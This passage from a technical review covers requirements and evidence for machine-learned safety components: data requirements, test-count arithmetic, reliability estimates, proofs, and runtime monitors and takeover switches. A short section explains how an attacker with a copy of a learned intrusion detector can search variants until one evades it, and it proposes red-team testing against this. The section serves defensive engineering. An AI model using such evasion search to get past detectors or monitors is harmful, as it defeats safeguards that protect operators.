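A network gets its working definition of a pedestrian from its training examples, so the choice of examples is partly a choice about what the component should do. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe a proposal by Aravantinos and Diehl to replace conventional low-level requirements with the training datasets, network architecture and learning settings. A less drastic approach is to write requirements for the data alongside the others. AMLAS, the York assurance process, groups these under four headings, shown here with invented examples:

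- **Relevance:** every image comes from a forward-facing camera mounted 1.2 to 1.6 metres above the road.
- **Completeness:** the set contains at least 500 images for each combination of light, weather and distance.
- **Accuracy:** two people label each image independently, and a third settles any disagreement.
- **Balance:** no combination of conditions has more than twice as many images as any other.

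*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) develops data requirements for a pedestrian detector from a similar list of desirable properties.

The headings need a benchmark. Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out that words such as "sufficient" and "consistent" are subjective without one, and they found only one attempt to provide it. In that work, Barzamini and Rahimi collect the concepts and variations that matter in a field, partly by automated text analysis, and compare them with the dataset's contents. The comparison can show that a dataset lacks pedestrians with umbrellas if the texts mention them, but it can't show anything missing from both the texts and the dataset.

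Training and test sets may also need different requirements. Equal numbers of day and night images may help a network learn, but testers have to weight their results by the input profile. A dataset can meet all four example requirements and still produce a poor network, so a functional requirement still has to limit the network's errors.

### Ten attributes for data and models

Valiaveedu offers his own list of what to look for, with five attributes for datasets and five for models. Each is a single line:

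| Code | Attribute | What a tester would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| D.1 | Dataset is inclusive of operational parameters | Which parameters, and over what ranges? |
| D.2 | Dataset relates to the physical design of operations | What would count as unrelated? |
| D.3 | Data preparation sets are representative of the system | Which sets, and compared with which input profile? |
| D.4 | Dataset is inclusive of rare events | Which events, and how many examples of each? |
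| D.5 | Self-learning reinforces safety | Measured how, and after which updates? |
| M.1 | Model is appropriate for application | Compared with what alternatives? |
| M.2 | Metrics represent the efficacy of the model | Which metrics, and how do they relate to harm? |
| M.3 | Model is evaluated for operational conditions | Which conditions, and against what limits? |
| M.4 | Architecture has established model limits | What are the limits, and what happens beyond them? |
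| M.5 | Model performs in integrated ecosystem | Which function, and with what probability of failure? |

A component cannot pass or fail any of these, because none has a threshold or a test. Two careful reviewers could disagree about any of them given the same evidence. For example, a reviewer could have accepted M.2 after seeing a high value on a standard metric, but the network in the earlier lane-detection example had a recall of 0.985 and still missed the markings in 150 consecutive frames.

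The attributes are more useful as headings for a review, where reviewers can use them to ask about matters that no single part of the system covers. Valiaveedu says a failure in one of these areas calls for a deeper evaluation of the system rather than a repair to one subsystem. He also wants reviewers to judge the data and the model together, which makes sense when the data supply the definition the model learns.

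The wording can also hide conflicts. D.3 asks for representative data and D.4 asks for rare events, but a single dataset may not be able to provide both. Like the thermistor readings above 90, a rare event may not appear at all in a representative set. A team can resolve this by applying D.3 and D.4 to different sets. Here is D.4 rewritten as a testable requirement for a pedestrian detector:

> For each event on the project's rare-event list, the test set shall contain at least 200 separate encounters, recorded at different times or places. None shall come from a recording used in training. Two people shall label each encounter independently. The test team shall report the number of misses for each event separately.

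The list might include a person lying in the road, a wheelchair user at night, and someone stepping out from behind a parked van. The figure of 200 comes from a limit of 0.01 on the miss rate. With the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior used for the ventilation controller, 200 independent encounters without a miss are just enough to support that limit at 95% confidence. One miss would raise the 95th percentile to about 0.019, and the team would need more encounters.

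An auditor can now check each sentence against the records, and the team can estimate how much testing the original wording would require. If one of the events happens once in 10,000 km of driving, collecting 200 encounters takes about 2 million km. The team would probably stage or simulate most of these encounters and would then have to show that they resemble real ones. The rewritten requirement still covers only the listed events, so a rare event that nobody thought of remains untested.

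### Drafting specifications with language models

Much of the material for these requirements is in traffic regulations, accident reports and operating procedures, and turning it into precise statements by hand is slow. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using foundation models to write first drafts. These large general-purpose models include language models and models that also interpret images. A separate tool or a person would check each draft, and the model would use any errors found to revise it. The paper is a research agenda, but it describes some systems that already work this way.

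One of these, TARGET, turns written traffic rules into tests for automated driving. A model first translates a rule into a small, purpose-built formal language. Conventional software then checks that the translation is valid, finds a suitable route and sets the parameters for a simulated scenario. Zheng and colleagues say, without giving figures, that dividing the work this way improves accuracy. A second system, SAFE, uses accident reports, including sketches of the road, to build scenarios that reproduce or vary the crash. Researchers have also had models propose specifications for conventional software, then used a verification tool to test and help refine them.

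Zheng and colleagues' larger goal, still only a proposal, is a "living assurance specification", a collection in which engineers could trace each requirement from its source to its tests and to the conditions monitored in service. They list unsolved problems, including how to resolve conflicts between sources and how to express uncertainty in a specification instead of only true-or-false conditions. The second problem matters for functional requirements because TARGET and SAFE produce test scenarios, which don't specify how often a component may fail.

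Zheng and colleagues also warn that a generated formula can be valid and still misrepresent its source or omit an exception. They give "maintain a safe distance" as an instruction whose meaning depends on context. Suppose a model translates it as "the gap in metres shall be at least twice the speed in metres per second". This formula requires a reasonable 62 metres at 31 metres per second but no gap at a standstill, so a car could stop in contact with the one in front. A tool that checks only for syntax errors and contradictions would accept it. A reviewer could catch the mistake by writing down a few situations and the answers she expects before reading the draft, then running the formula on them.

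The same approach could help with "pedestrian". A language model could suggest borderline cases for the labelling guidelines, such as a person on a scooter or someone in a bulky costume, and a tool could check the guidelines for contradictions. The people responsible for the car would still have to decide which of those cases it must stop for.

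## What evidence can show that a functional requirement is met?

The ventilation network switched on the fan in all 10,000 tests above 75, but that was too few tests to show that it met its limit of 0.0001. Testing gives the most direct evidence that a functional requirement is met, but the number of tests needed rises steeply as the limit falls. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each test and for proofs that could replace some of the testing.

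### How many tests a limit requires

Suppose a component fails with probability p on each demand, and testers draw n independent demands from the input profile. The probability that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the team sees no failures in a test that a component this bad would pass only 5% of the time, it can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the number of tests:

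n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. It gives about 30,000 tests without a failure for a limit of 10⁻⁴, and about 3 million for a limit of 10⁻⁶.

The Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior used for the ventilation table requires about 1.9/p tests, which is why 20,000 tests would have been enough there. A flat prior requires 3/p. Using the first prior therefore reduces the number of tests by more than a third, and a sceptical reviewer may not accept the reduction.

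If the team allows some failures, it needs more tests:

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Tests for a limit of 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 47,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/p | 78,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/p | 170,000 |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it moves down the table each time a failure appears, the confidence is no longer 95%.

The shortest test is also the one a good component is most likely to fail. A component whose true failure probability is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 3/p tests without a failure. The same component would pass the longest test in the table, which allows ten failures, about 76% of the time.

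The same arithmetic applies to the two figures that Bye contrasts, 94% correct answers and the "10E-6" of nuclear process control. About 50 tests without an error would show that an error rate is below 6%. The amount of testing needed for the nuclear figure depends on its unit, which Bye doesn't give. Showing a rate below one failure in a million demands would take 3 million tests without a failure, while showing a rate below one failure in a million hours would take 3 million hours without one, or 342 years for a single controller. Read strictly, "10E-6" means 10 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 100,000, which would cut both numbers by a factor of ten. Even that would be far more testing than most projects attempt.

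### Which tests count

Only independent draws from the input profile count toward the 3/p rule. If a tester gives a frozen network the same reading, 71.3, thirty thousand times, she learns only what it does at 71.3. Rerunning an old test log also adds no new evidence.

Nearly identical inputs add little evidence. At one reading a second, a controller collects 3 million readings in 35 days, but if the room overheats once a day, those readings cover only 35 separate episodes. Collecting 30,000 episodes from one room would take 82 years. A thousand rooms could supply 30,000 in a month, but would need about eight years to supply 3 million. A test rig can produce episodes much faster, but the engineers need to show that it produces each kind of demand as often as the profile specifies.

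The count also starts again whenever developers retrain the network, so a team that finds and fixes one failure a month may never finish a test that takes a year. Developers can reuse the inputs that exposed a fault to check that it has gone, but those inputs are no longer random draws, because the developers have worked to make the network pass them.

Finally, every test needs a correct answer to compare with the component's output. The thermistor reading provides one automatically. For images, people usually have to provide it, and their labelling mistakes would far outnumber the failures of a component with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶.

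### Testing the neighbourhood of each example

One way to learn more from a labelled example is to test many inputs close to it, on the assumption that they share its label. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, built a reliability model for classifiers on this idea, which Dong and colleagues later extended. Zhao and colleagues explain it with a challenge set by the company Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points on a square into two classes. The points could stand for red and green traffic lights. The model has four steps:

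1. **Divide the input space into cells.** Each cell has to be small enough to contain only one correct label. In the data, the measured separation between points of different classes was 0.004013, so the team used cells 0.004 wide, which gives a grid of 250 by 250.
2. **Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell.** The team places a small, smooth bump at every data point and adds the bumps together. The height of the resulting surface at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, is that cell's share of the demands.
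3. **Estimate the chance of error in each cell.** The team runs the network on random points in the cell and counts the wrong answers. If the data in a cell have conflicting labels, it assumes that the network is always wrong there.
4. **Combine the estimates.** The failure probability is the sum, over all cells, of the share of demands multiplied by the chance of error.

The last step is the same weighted sum as in the ventilation table, with 62,500 cells instead of three ranges. The plain average error over all cells is 0.0030, but the weighted sum is 0.0049, because the network makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where most of the points fall.

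Zhao and colleagues applied the model to five data sets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object:

| Data set | Cells examined | Error on the test set | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 62,500 | 0.0180 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse artificial points | 62,500 | 0.0800 | 0.0083 |
| Dense artificial points | 250,000 | 0.0079 | 0.0052 |
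| MNIST | 170,000 | 0.0235 | 0.0365 |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 0.0853 | 0.234 |

The first two rows are a reason for caution. If the test set represents the input profile, as the model assumes, the test error is a fair estimate of the failure probability. The two columns should therefore roughly agree, but for the sparse points they differ by a factor of almost ten. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the networks' robustness.

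A more worrying possibility is that the treatment of empty cells lowers the estimate. When a cell contains no data, the team decides its correct label by a vote among the network's own answers. If the network answers "green" throughout a cell that should be red, the vote labels the cell green and the estimated error is zero. This would lower the estimate most where data are sparsest, which matches the table. Zhao and colleagues assume that the network does better than random guessing in every cell, but they concede that this is a strong assumption if the network has regions where it performs very badly, which are the regions a safety assessor most wants to find.

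The published upper bound for the Siemens example also needs checking. The paper reports an estimate of 0.004891 and an upper bound of 0.004899 at 97.5% confidence. Its formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate. The printed variance of 0.000004 gives a standard deviation of 0.002, which would put the bound at about 0.0088. The published bound is right only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation rather than the variance.

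### Where the cells run out

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 250 divisions per input, two inputs give 62,500 cells, three give about 16 million, and eight give more than 10¹⁹. Almost all of these cells would be empty, so nearly all the labels would come from the network's own votes.

Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress the images, turning each MNIST image into 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image into 16. They divided the space of these numbers into cells and examined only the cells that inputs fall in most often. For each of those cells, they measured errors in small regions of pixel values around sample images. At 6.74 seconds per cell, the CIFAR-10 run would take about 43 hours on one machine.

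Examining only the most common cells limits the claim the model can support. Zhao and colleagues suggest covering, for instance, 99% of expected inputs and assuming that the network fails on the rest. That assumption adds 0.01 to the failure probability, a hundred times the ventilation limit of 0.0001. Using an average instead of the worst case would lower the figure, but this assumes that the network does as well on unusual inputs as on common ones.

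The model also assumes that every small change to an image within a region is equally likely. In real images, light, weather and dirt on the lens alter many pixels together. The image estimates in the table are higher than the test error partly because they include errors on slightly altered images, and nobody knows how often a camera would produce such images.

The extended version by Dong and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. It samples regions at random instead of taking the most common cells, and estimates a failure probability of 0.00047 for a network trained normally on MNIST. The 2021 estimate was 0.0365, about 77 times as high, although the test error was 0.0235 in both papers. Dong and colleagues attribute their low figure to a very uneven input profile, in which some images carry much more weight than others. A safety case could hardly rely on either figure when the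 choice of regions and weights changes the estimate this much.

For a single region, the method can estimate extremely small probabilities. Dong and colleagues estimated the chance of error around one MNIST image at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. The software measures how close each altered image comes to changing the network's answer, keeps the closest tenth, generates more images near those, and repeats. Eighteen such steps correspond to a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. This is far more efficient than running the 5 × 10¹⁸ tests that the 3/p rule would require, which nobody could do, but the result applies only to random changes to one picture whose label is already known, not to other pictures.

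Dong and colleagues compared their method with plain random sampling on CORONET, a tool that uses 11 inputs to predict how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. Their estimates agreed with those from 100,000 random samples. This supports the sampling technique for a component with few inputs, but doesn't resolve the problems with labels and profiles for images.

Evidence of robustness can't replace evidence of accuracy. Dong and colleagues studied a small ground robot that uses a network to recognize traffic signs. They trained the network on deliberately altered images to make it more robust, but its average precision on the test set fell from 0.99 to 0.80. They warn that a loss this large can make the component less reliable overall.

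### Judging a prediction by nearby training data

Idaho National Laboratory has developed reliability methods for digital controls in nuclear plants. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates the failure probability of conventional software from its development process, using the chance of human error in each task and the quality of the reviews. For learned components it uses the training data instead, on the assumption that the data determine what a network does and that its architecture matters little. This assumption is doubtful, because two networks trained on the same data can make different mistakes.

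Their method, Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation (DARE), scores each prediction while the system is running. It compares the new input and the network's prediction with the N nearest training examples:

r = Q × (average of K over the N examples)

Q measures how well the network performs on its training data. K measures how close an input is to a training example, and falls from 1 at the example towards 0 far away. For each measured quantity, engineers set an "interpolation length" that controls how quickly K falls. With the default settings, K is 0.2 at half this length. If r is below a chosen threshold, the control system ignores the prediction and uses another method.

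Shorthill and colleagues tested DARE on a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. In each simulated accident, one of two coolant pumps slows down and the other speeds up to compensate. A neural network receives the total coolant flow and the temperature above the core, and predicts the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel, which operators can't measure directly. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 10 °C of the simulated value.

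The team trained the network on 125 simulated accidents with fuel temperatures between 606 and 698 °C and prepared three test sets of 255 accidents each. One resembled the training data, another included temperatures up to 728 °C, and the third stayed between 605 and 630 °C. Shorthill and colleagues report that DARE can reduce how often a system accepts wrong predictions when the training data are sparse or poorly suited to the operating conditions, or when the inputs shift. They caution that their analyses demonstrate a method and don't fully represent any real control system. *Evaluating the reliability of machine-learning-based predictions used in nuclear power plant instrumentation* (2024), a journal article on the same problem, cites the same experimental control system and reactor benchmark.

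Shorthill and colleagues call r an "instantaneous success rate", but it is better understood as a measure of how much training data supports the prediction. It is not a success probability that engineers could compare with a limit, because its value depends on the chosen interpolation length. Suppose that Q is 0.98, only one quantity matters, and all the nearest training examples are 1 °C away. With an interpolation length of 10 °C, r is 0.71. If an engineer changes the length to 20 °C, r rises to 0.83, although neither the network nor the prediction has changed.

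A functional requirement could limit two of DARE's error rates: the share of accepted predictions that are wrong and the share of correct predictions that DARE rejects. Testers can measure both when they know the true temperature. A set of 255 accidents with 2,000 time steps each contains 510,000 predictions, but the predictions within an accident are closely related, so the 3/p rule should be applied to the number of accidents. If a system got through all 255 accidents without accepting a wrong prediction, the team could claim a failure probability below about 0.012 per accident. That claim would apply only where the mix of accidents matches the one in the simulation.

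### Counting successes and failures by situation

Field data can add to tests run before installation. Developers can run a component in shadow mode, recording its outputs without letting the system act on them. The simplest analysis pools all the results to estimate one failure probability. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) instead divides the operational design domain (ODD) into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate record for each.

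They express each record as an opinion with three parts that add up to 1. After r successes and s failures, these are:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no observations, the uncertainty is 1. The method is the beta update with a flat prior, written so that a lack of evidence is easy to see. When the situation is not known for sure, the method divides each observation among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. If the chance of rain is 80%, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

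Herd and colleagues first simulated a component in eight situations over 5,000 cycles. The estimated failure rates approached those built into the simulation but remained more uncertain for rare situations. The simulation satisfied all of the method's assumptions, so this result confirms that the method works when those assumptions hold.

They then tested an object detector on 10,000 road images from BDD100K, a public driving data set. These are some of the results for detecting people:

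| Situation | People in the images | People detected | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure does not show the poor result in fog. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate records into one overall opinion, the expected recall was the same as in the pooled analysis, but the uncertainty was 21 times as large. Across the four kinds of object they report, the uncertainty was 15 to 25 times as large. The extra uncertainty comes from situations with little data and from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs.

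The foggy row also shows that finding a failure takes much less evidence than demonstrating that a detector works. With only 22 people, the 95% range for recall is wide, from roughly 0.10 to 0.44, but all of it is below the pooled figure. An engineer therefore already has good reason to keep the detector out of fog at dawn and dusk. Showing that an improved detector works there would take far more data. Even a limit of 0.01 on missed people would require 300 foggy examples, and only about one person in 1,100 in these images appears in those conditions, so the team would have to label about 336,000 people. A limit of 10⁻⁴ would require labelling more than 33 million.

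These counts overstate the evidence, because several people in one foggy image are not independent tests. The results also depend on assigning images to the right situation. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved clear-weather results into the foggy record, even small amounts visibly improved the detector's estimated performance in fog. The prior also matters when data are scarce. Changing it from pessimistic to optimistic raised the foggy estimate from 0.217 to 0.283 but barely changed the estimate for clear days.

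### What engineers can prove

Proof is attractive because it covers inputs that nobody has tested. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, conclude that existing methods can't provide the guarantees that safety-critical systems need. They consider it infeasible in practice to guarantee that a learned component never fails, because its environment is too uncertain. They think engineers could achieve a statistical guarantee instead:

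P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

With ε set to 0.0001 and δ to 0.05, this has the same form as the ventilation requirement. Bensalem and colleagues expect to achieve it only for a network paired with a run-time monitor that rejects doubtful inputs. They plan to combine the error rate among accepted inputs with the chance that the monitor can confidently classify the next input, but they leave the derivation to future work.

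They also explain why an argument available for some conventional software doesn't work for learned components. Assessors may consider it possible that a carefully specified and verified program has no faults. A program with no faults will never fail, however many demands it meets, so the argument can support a stronger claim than testing alone. People find failures in neural networks too easily for it to be believable that a network has no faults.

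Engineers can still prove some properties of a small network. Suppose an invented ventilation network reads the thermistor, t, and the outdoor temperature, s. It calculates:

- h₁ = max(0, t − 60)
- h₂ = max(0, s − 90)
- score = h₁ − 0.2 × h₂ − 10

The network switches on the fan when the score is above zero. If t is between 75 and 110, h₁ is at least 15. If s is between 40 and 110, h₂ is at most 20. The score is therefore at least 15 − 4 − 10 = 1, so the fan is on for every combination of readings in these ranges. This proof by interval arithmetic makes the 30,000 tests above 75 unnecessary and rules out a fault above 90 that random tests would probably miss.

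The same calculation can't prove the rule just above 70, because the network breaks it there. At t = 71 and s = 110, the score is −3 and the fan stays off. An engineer could use the proof for t above 75 and estimate the failure probability for t between 70 and 75 by testing.

Proof becomes harder as networks grow. Interval arithmetic takes the worst value of each intermediate result, even when those values could never occur together, so the final range can become too wide to be useful. Bensalem and colleagues report that approximate methods like this can handle up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while modern networks have millions. Dong and colleagues tried one such tool on the region around the MNIST image, where sampling had given an estimated chance of error near 10⁻¹⁹. The tool returned "unverified", which means it found neither a proof nor a failure.

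A proof also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, such as "all readings from 75 to 110". "All images that contain a pedestrian" is not a mathematical description, so for images engineers can usually prove only that small pixel changes don't alter the answer. This doesn't show that the answer was right.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Applying the 3/p rule to limits from the earlier examples shows where testing becomes impractical:

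| Requirement | Limit | Evidence needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation, readings from 70 to 72 | 0.002 per demand | 1,500 tests |
| Aircraft warning of "No Entry" signs | 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign | 15,000 signs |
| Ventilation, readings above 75 | 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 tests |
| Nuclear process control, if Bye means demands | 10⁻⁶ per demand | 3 million tests |
| Car staying in its safe drivable area | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours |

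When every test needs a separate real encounter and a human label, many projects can realistically test for limits between 0.01 and 0.001, and a well-funded one can test for 10⁻⁴. Direct testing is not a practical way to show that the driving target is met. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, they would take more than eight years to complete 300 million hours, and developers would almost certainly replace the network before then.

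If a rig generates the inputs and a simple rule checks the outputs, a small network can complete 3 million tests quickly. The input profile is then the weakest part of the evidence. Suppose the profile omits a kind of demand that makes up one in 100,000 of those in service, and the network always fails on it. The true failure probability is then at least 10⁻⁵, however many tests the network passes. To claim 10⁻⁶, engineers would have to show that the demands missing from the profile make up less than one in a million of those in service. They might manage this for an equipment room with two sensors by testing the whole input range or proving that the requirement holds across it, but they have no comparable method for a public road.

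Stricter limits therefore need other safeguards, so that the claim doesn't depend on one component alone. If the network and the relay that starts the fan at 80 each fail on one demand in a thousand, and their failures are independent, they fail together on one demand in a million. Engineers can then run about 3,000 failure-free tests on each device instead of 3 million on the pair. The back-up should be conventional. Bye notes that engineers have traditionally secured emergency shutdown systems through diversity, analog back-up and formal methods, and he doesn't think that field is ready for AI.

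The engineers also have to justify assuming that the network and the relay fail independently. If both use the same thermistor, one faulty sensor can disable both. If that sensor failed on about 0.00043 of demands, like those in the NRC's data, it alone would cause about 430 times as many failures as a limit of 10⁻⁶ allows.

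## What should be required when inputs leave the profile or the component keeps learning?

A functional requirement covers only the inputs in its profile. If the owner of a room that heats up quickly installs equipment that keeps the room just above 70, the ventilation network becomes almost three times as likely to fail on a demand, although nobody has changed the network. Engineers therefore also need requirements for detecting when the profile no longer fits, and for what the system must do then. A component that keeps learning has the opposite problem, because it changes even if its inputs don't.

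### How a profile stops being true

The operating environment or the sensors can drift. New equipment can change how often each temperature occurs, and an ageing thermistor can start to read low. Each reading still looks ordinary, so checking inputs one at a time won't detect the drift.

A rare condition may also be missing from the profile because nobody thought of it. A fire could push the thermistor to 130, and a range check would catch that because the operational design domain (ODD) ends at 110. It would be harder to catch the effect of a van idling beside the outdoor sensor. Suppose the outdoor reading rises to 110, which is within its range, while the room is at 71. The small network in the earlier proof example leaves the fan off for that combination.

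Finally, an attacker can choose inputs because the component fails on them.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

A learned intrusion detector reads records of network traffic and raises an alert when it finds an attack. In tests on past attacks, such a detector might miss one in 1,000. The people behind those attacks weren't trying to evade this detector, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it would miss an attacker who is.

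An attacker with a copy of the detector can try variants of an attack in private until one gets through. If each variant independently has a probability p of getting through, trying about 3/p variants gives him a 95% chance of finding one that does, by the same 3/p rule that testers use. If the detector misses one variant in 1,000, he needs about 3,000 variants. Because the network is frozen, a variant that gets through in private will also get through in service every time he uses it.

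A limit on the worst row of the detector's failure table is therefore still too weak. Even a single row is an average over many inputs, and the attacker needs only one that always gets through. No realistic amount of testing can show that no such attack exists. A team can write a weaker requirement that is testable:

> For each attack type on the project's list, a test team with a copy of the detector shall spend 20 working days looking for a variant that still works but raises no alert within 60 seconds. If the team finds one, the detector fails for that attack type.

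A pass shows only that this team couldn't evade the detector in 20 days. The safety case also needs rules that work no matter how the attacker disguises the traffic, such as a firewall rule that blocks every control command from an office computer.

An attacker may also want to cause alarms. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, warn that an attacker could craft inputs that push a system into a degraded mode and so deny service to its users. A worst-case requirement should therefore cover false alarms as well as missed attacks. The Dstl templates leave the definition of the attacker to others. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025) describes a six-phase process for testing learned cyber-defence agents, built around identifying and estimating risks. Testers following such a process would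 still need a statement of what the attacker knows and can change.

### Detecting the departure

Engineers can define the ODD by measurable limits and have software check them continuously. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a self-parking car. It divides fog into five levels by visibility, with the densest below 60 metres, and sets similar ranges for light, rain, snow and speed.

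They also use decision trees to refine the limits using data from simulated drives. The results show why a person should review learned limits. For fast driving in heavy rain, one pair of rules places visibility up to 2,615 metres inside the ODD and greater visibility outside it. Either the simulator measures fog on a different scale from the paper's table, or the tree has learned a spurious pattern in the data.

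Bloomfield and colleagues describe three kinds of guard, shown here with invented ventilation examples:

| Guard | What triggers it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The outdoor reading is higher than any in the training data | A drifting thermistor whose readings stay in the normal range |
| Health | The fan command flips when a reading changes by 0.1 | A network that is consistently wrong |
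| Behaviour | The fan is off while the room is above 80 | A wrong command between 70 and 80 |

The behaviour guard is the most useful against conditions nobody listed, because it reacts to a hot room whatever the cause.

A network can also output a confidence estimate, but *GURU* (2026), citing earlier work by Ovadia and colleagues, warns that such estimates degrade when the data shift. They are therefore least reliable when a warning is most needed. Bloomfield and colleagues add that a confidence score learned in training isn't a probability. Developers must test to find a safe threshold for it, and recalibrate it after any change to the model.

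### Taking over in time

Detecting a departure only helps if the system then does something safe, quickly enough. Aviation has a standard for this, F3269, published by the standards body ASTM. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets out an architecture for run-time assurance with four trusted parts around the untrusted component:

- An input manager checks the incoming data.
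- A safety monitor watches the component, the wider system, or both.
- A recovery function supplies a safe alternative output.
- A switch passes on either the component's output or the recovery function's.

The standard's example is a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. The US Air Force uses a version of it on F-16s. The pilot is the untrusted component. When impact is imminent, an autopilot takes control, then hands it back once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

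Designers have to set two limits. The outer bounds mark the edge of the safe state, and crossing them means the run-time assurance has failed. The trigger threshold lies inside those bounds, and crossing it starts the takeover. The gap between the two has to allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

Drift can make a monitor act too late even when the monitor works exactly as specified. For the ventilation controller, suppose that equipment damage begins at 85, the room heats up by at most 2 degrees a minute, and the thermistor can read 1 degree low. Suppose also that it takes 90 seconds to detect the problem, start the fan and stop the temperature rising. The room gains 3 degrees in that time, so the threshold can be no higher than 85 − 3 − 1 = 81. The relay starts the fan at 80, which is just early enough. If new equipment doubles the heating rate, the threshold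 has to fall to 78, and the same relay acts too late.

The takeover rule is itself an operability requirement:

> When thermistor B reads 80 or above, the relay shall energize the ventilation within one second and keep it energized until thermistor B reads below 68.

A tester can check this with a few readings and a stopwatch. The gap between 80 and 68 prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth, which ASTM calls chattering.

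The rule also needs a safe state to switch to. For the equipment room, that is "fan on". A car can often slow down and stop, but not safely on a railway crossing, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. If an intrusion detector blocks all traffic when its output is uncertain, it may cut off an operator who needs to shut down a pump. The requirement may therefore have to name different safe states for different situations.

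The monitor and the recovery function must both work wherever the component is allowed to operate. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that designers must fill any gap in this coverage or forbid operation there. They also want the trusted parts to meet the level of assurance that the component's job demands. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) calls for a higher level than the component has. The two positions are compatible because designers use this architecture when the component can't reach the level its job demands.

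Valiaveedu proposes something similar called "Guardian Angels", deterministic systems that run in parallel with the learned component. A switch brings them in as risk rises. His examples are emergency diesel generators and a reactor protection system. The traditional systems would then provide safety, developers could optimize the learned component for usefulness, and reviewers wouldn't need to examine it in as much detail.

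The idea is sound, but Valiaveedu doesn't explain how the system would measure risk, what level of risk would trigger a Guardian Angel, or how quickly it would take over. A team could borrow the thresholds and timing requirements from F3269. The standard also tells designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for designing the component well, which limits how much a Guardian Angel can reduce the need for review.

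### Missed and needless takeovers

A monitor can fail to take over when it should, or take over when it shouldn't. Increasing its sensitivity makes the first error less common but the second more common.

Suppose a learned driving function gets into a situation it can't handle once in 10,000 hours. It then crashes unless the monitor stops the car. Suppose also that one needless emergency stop in 1,000 causes a crash, perhaps because another car hits it from behind. The table compares four invented settings over 10,000 hours:

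| Monitor | Dangerous situations missed | Needless stops | Crashes from misses | Crashes from needless stops | Total crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Very sensitive | 1% | 600 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Moderate | 10% | 60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Insensitive | 50% | 6 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

The very sensitive monitor misses the fewest dangerous situations but has almost four times as many crashes as the moderate one. A requirement that limited only missed takeovers would favour it. Its false-alarm rate could also look very low if counted per check, because 600 needless stops in 10,000 hours is one false alarm in 60,000 checks if it checks the car once a second. The requirement should therefore limit needless takeovers per hour. F3269 recommends defining an acceptable false-alarm rate in the specification of the wider system, where engineers can weigh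 it against the harm it causes.

"When the confidence score falls below 0.6, the backup shall take control" is a clear pass-or-fail rule, but it doesn't determine either error rate or specify how often a low score coincides with danger. A monitor like this needs its own functional requirement.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) write in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that existing runtime assurance designs are known to be overly conservative and can, in principle, still lead to safety violations. They use machine learning to find a better switching rule. They report that, in experiments with aircraft models, this rule can guarantee safety while leaving the experimental controller in charge for longer. The learned rule may be harder to read, however. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of their guards because it could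 make the guards' behaviour unverifiable, so a learned rule would need a convincing proof to justify its use.

Engineers can also make needless interventions less harmful. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes filters that adjust the component's command gradually instead of replacing it with the backup's. A car with such a filter might brake gently when the monitor's output is uncertain, which is less likely to cause a rear-end crash than an emergency stop.

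### Confining the component

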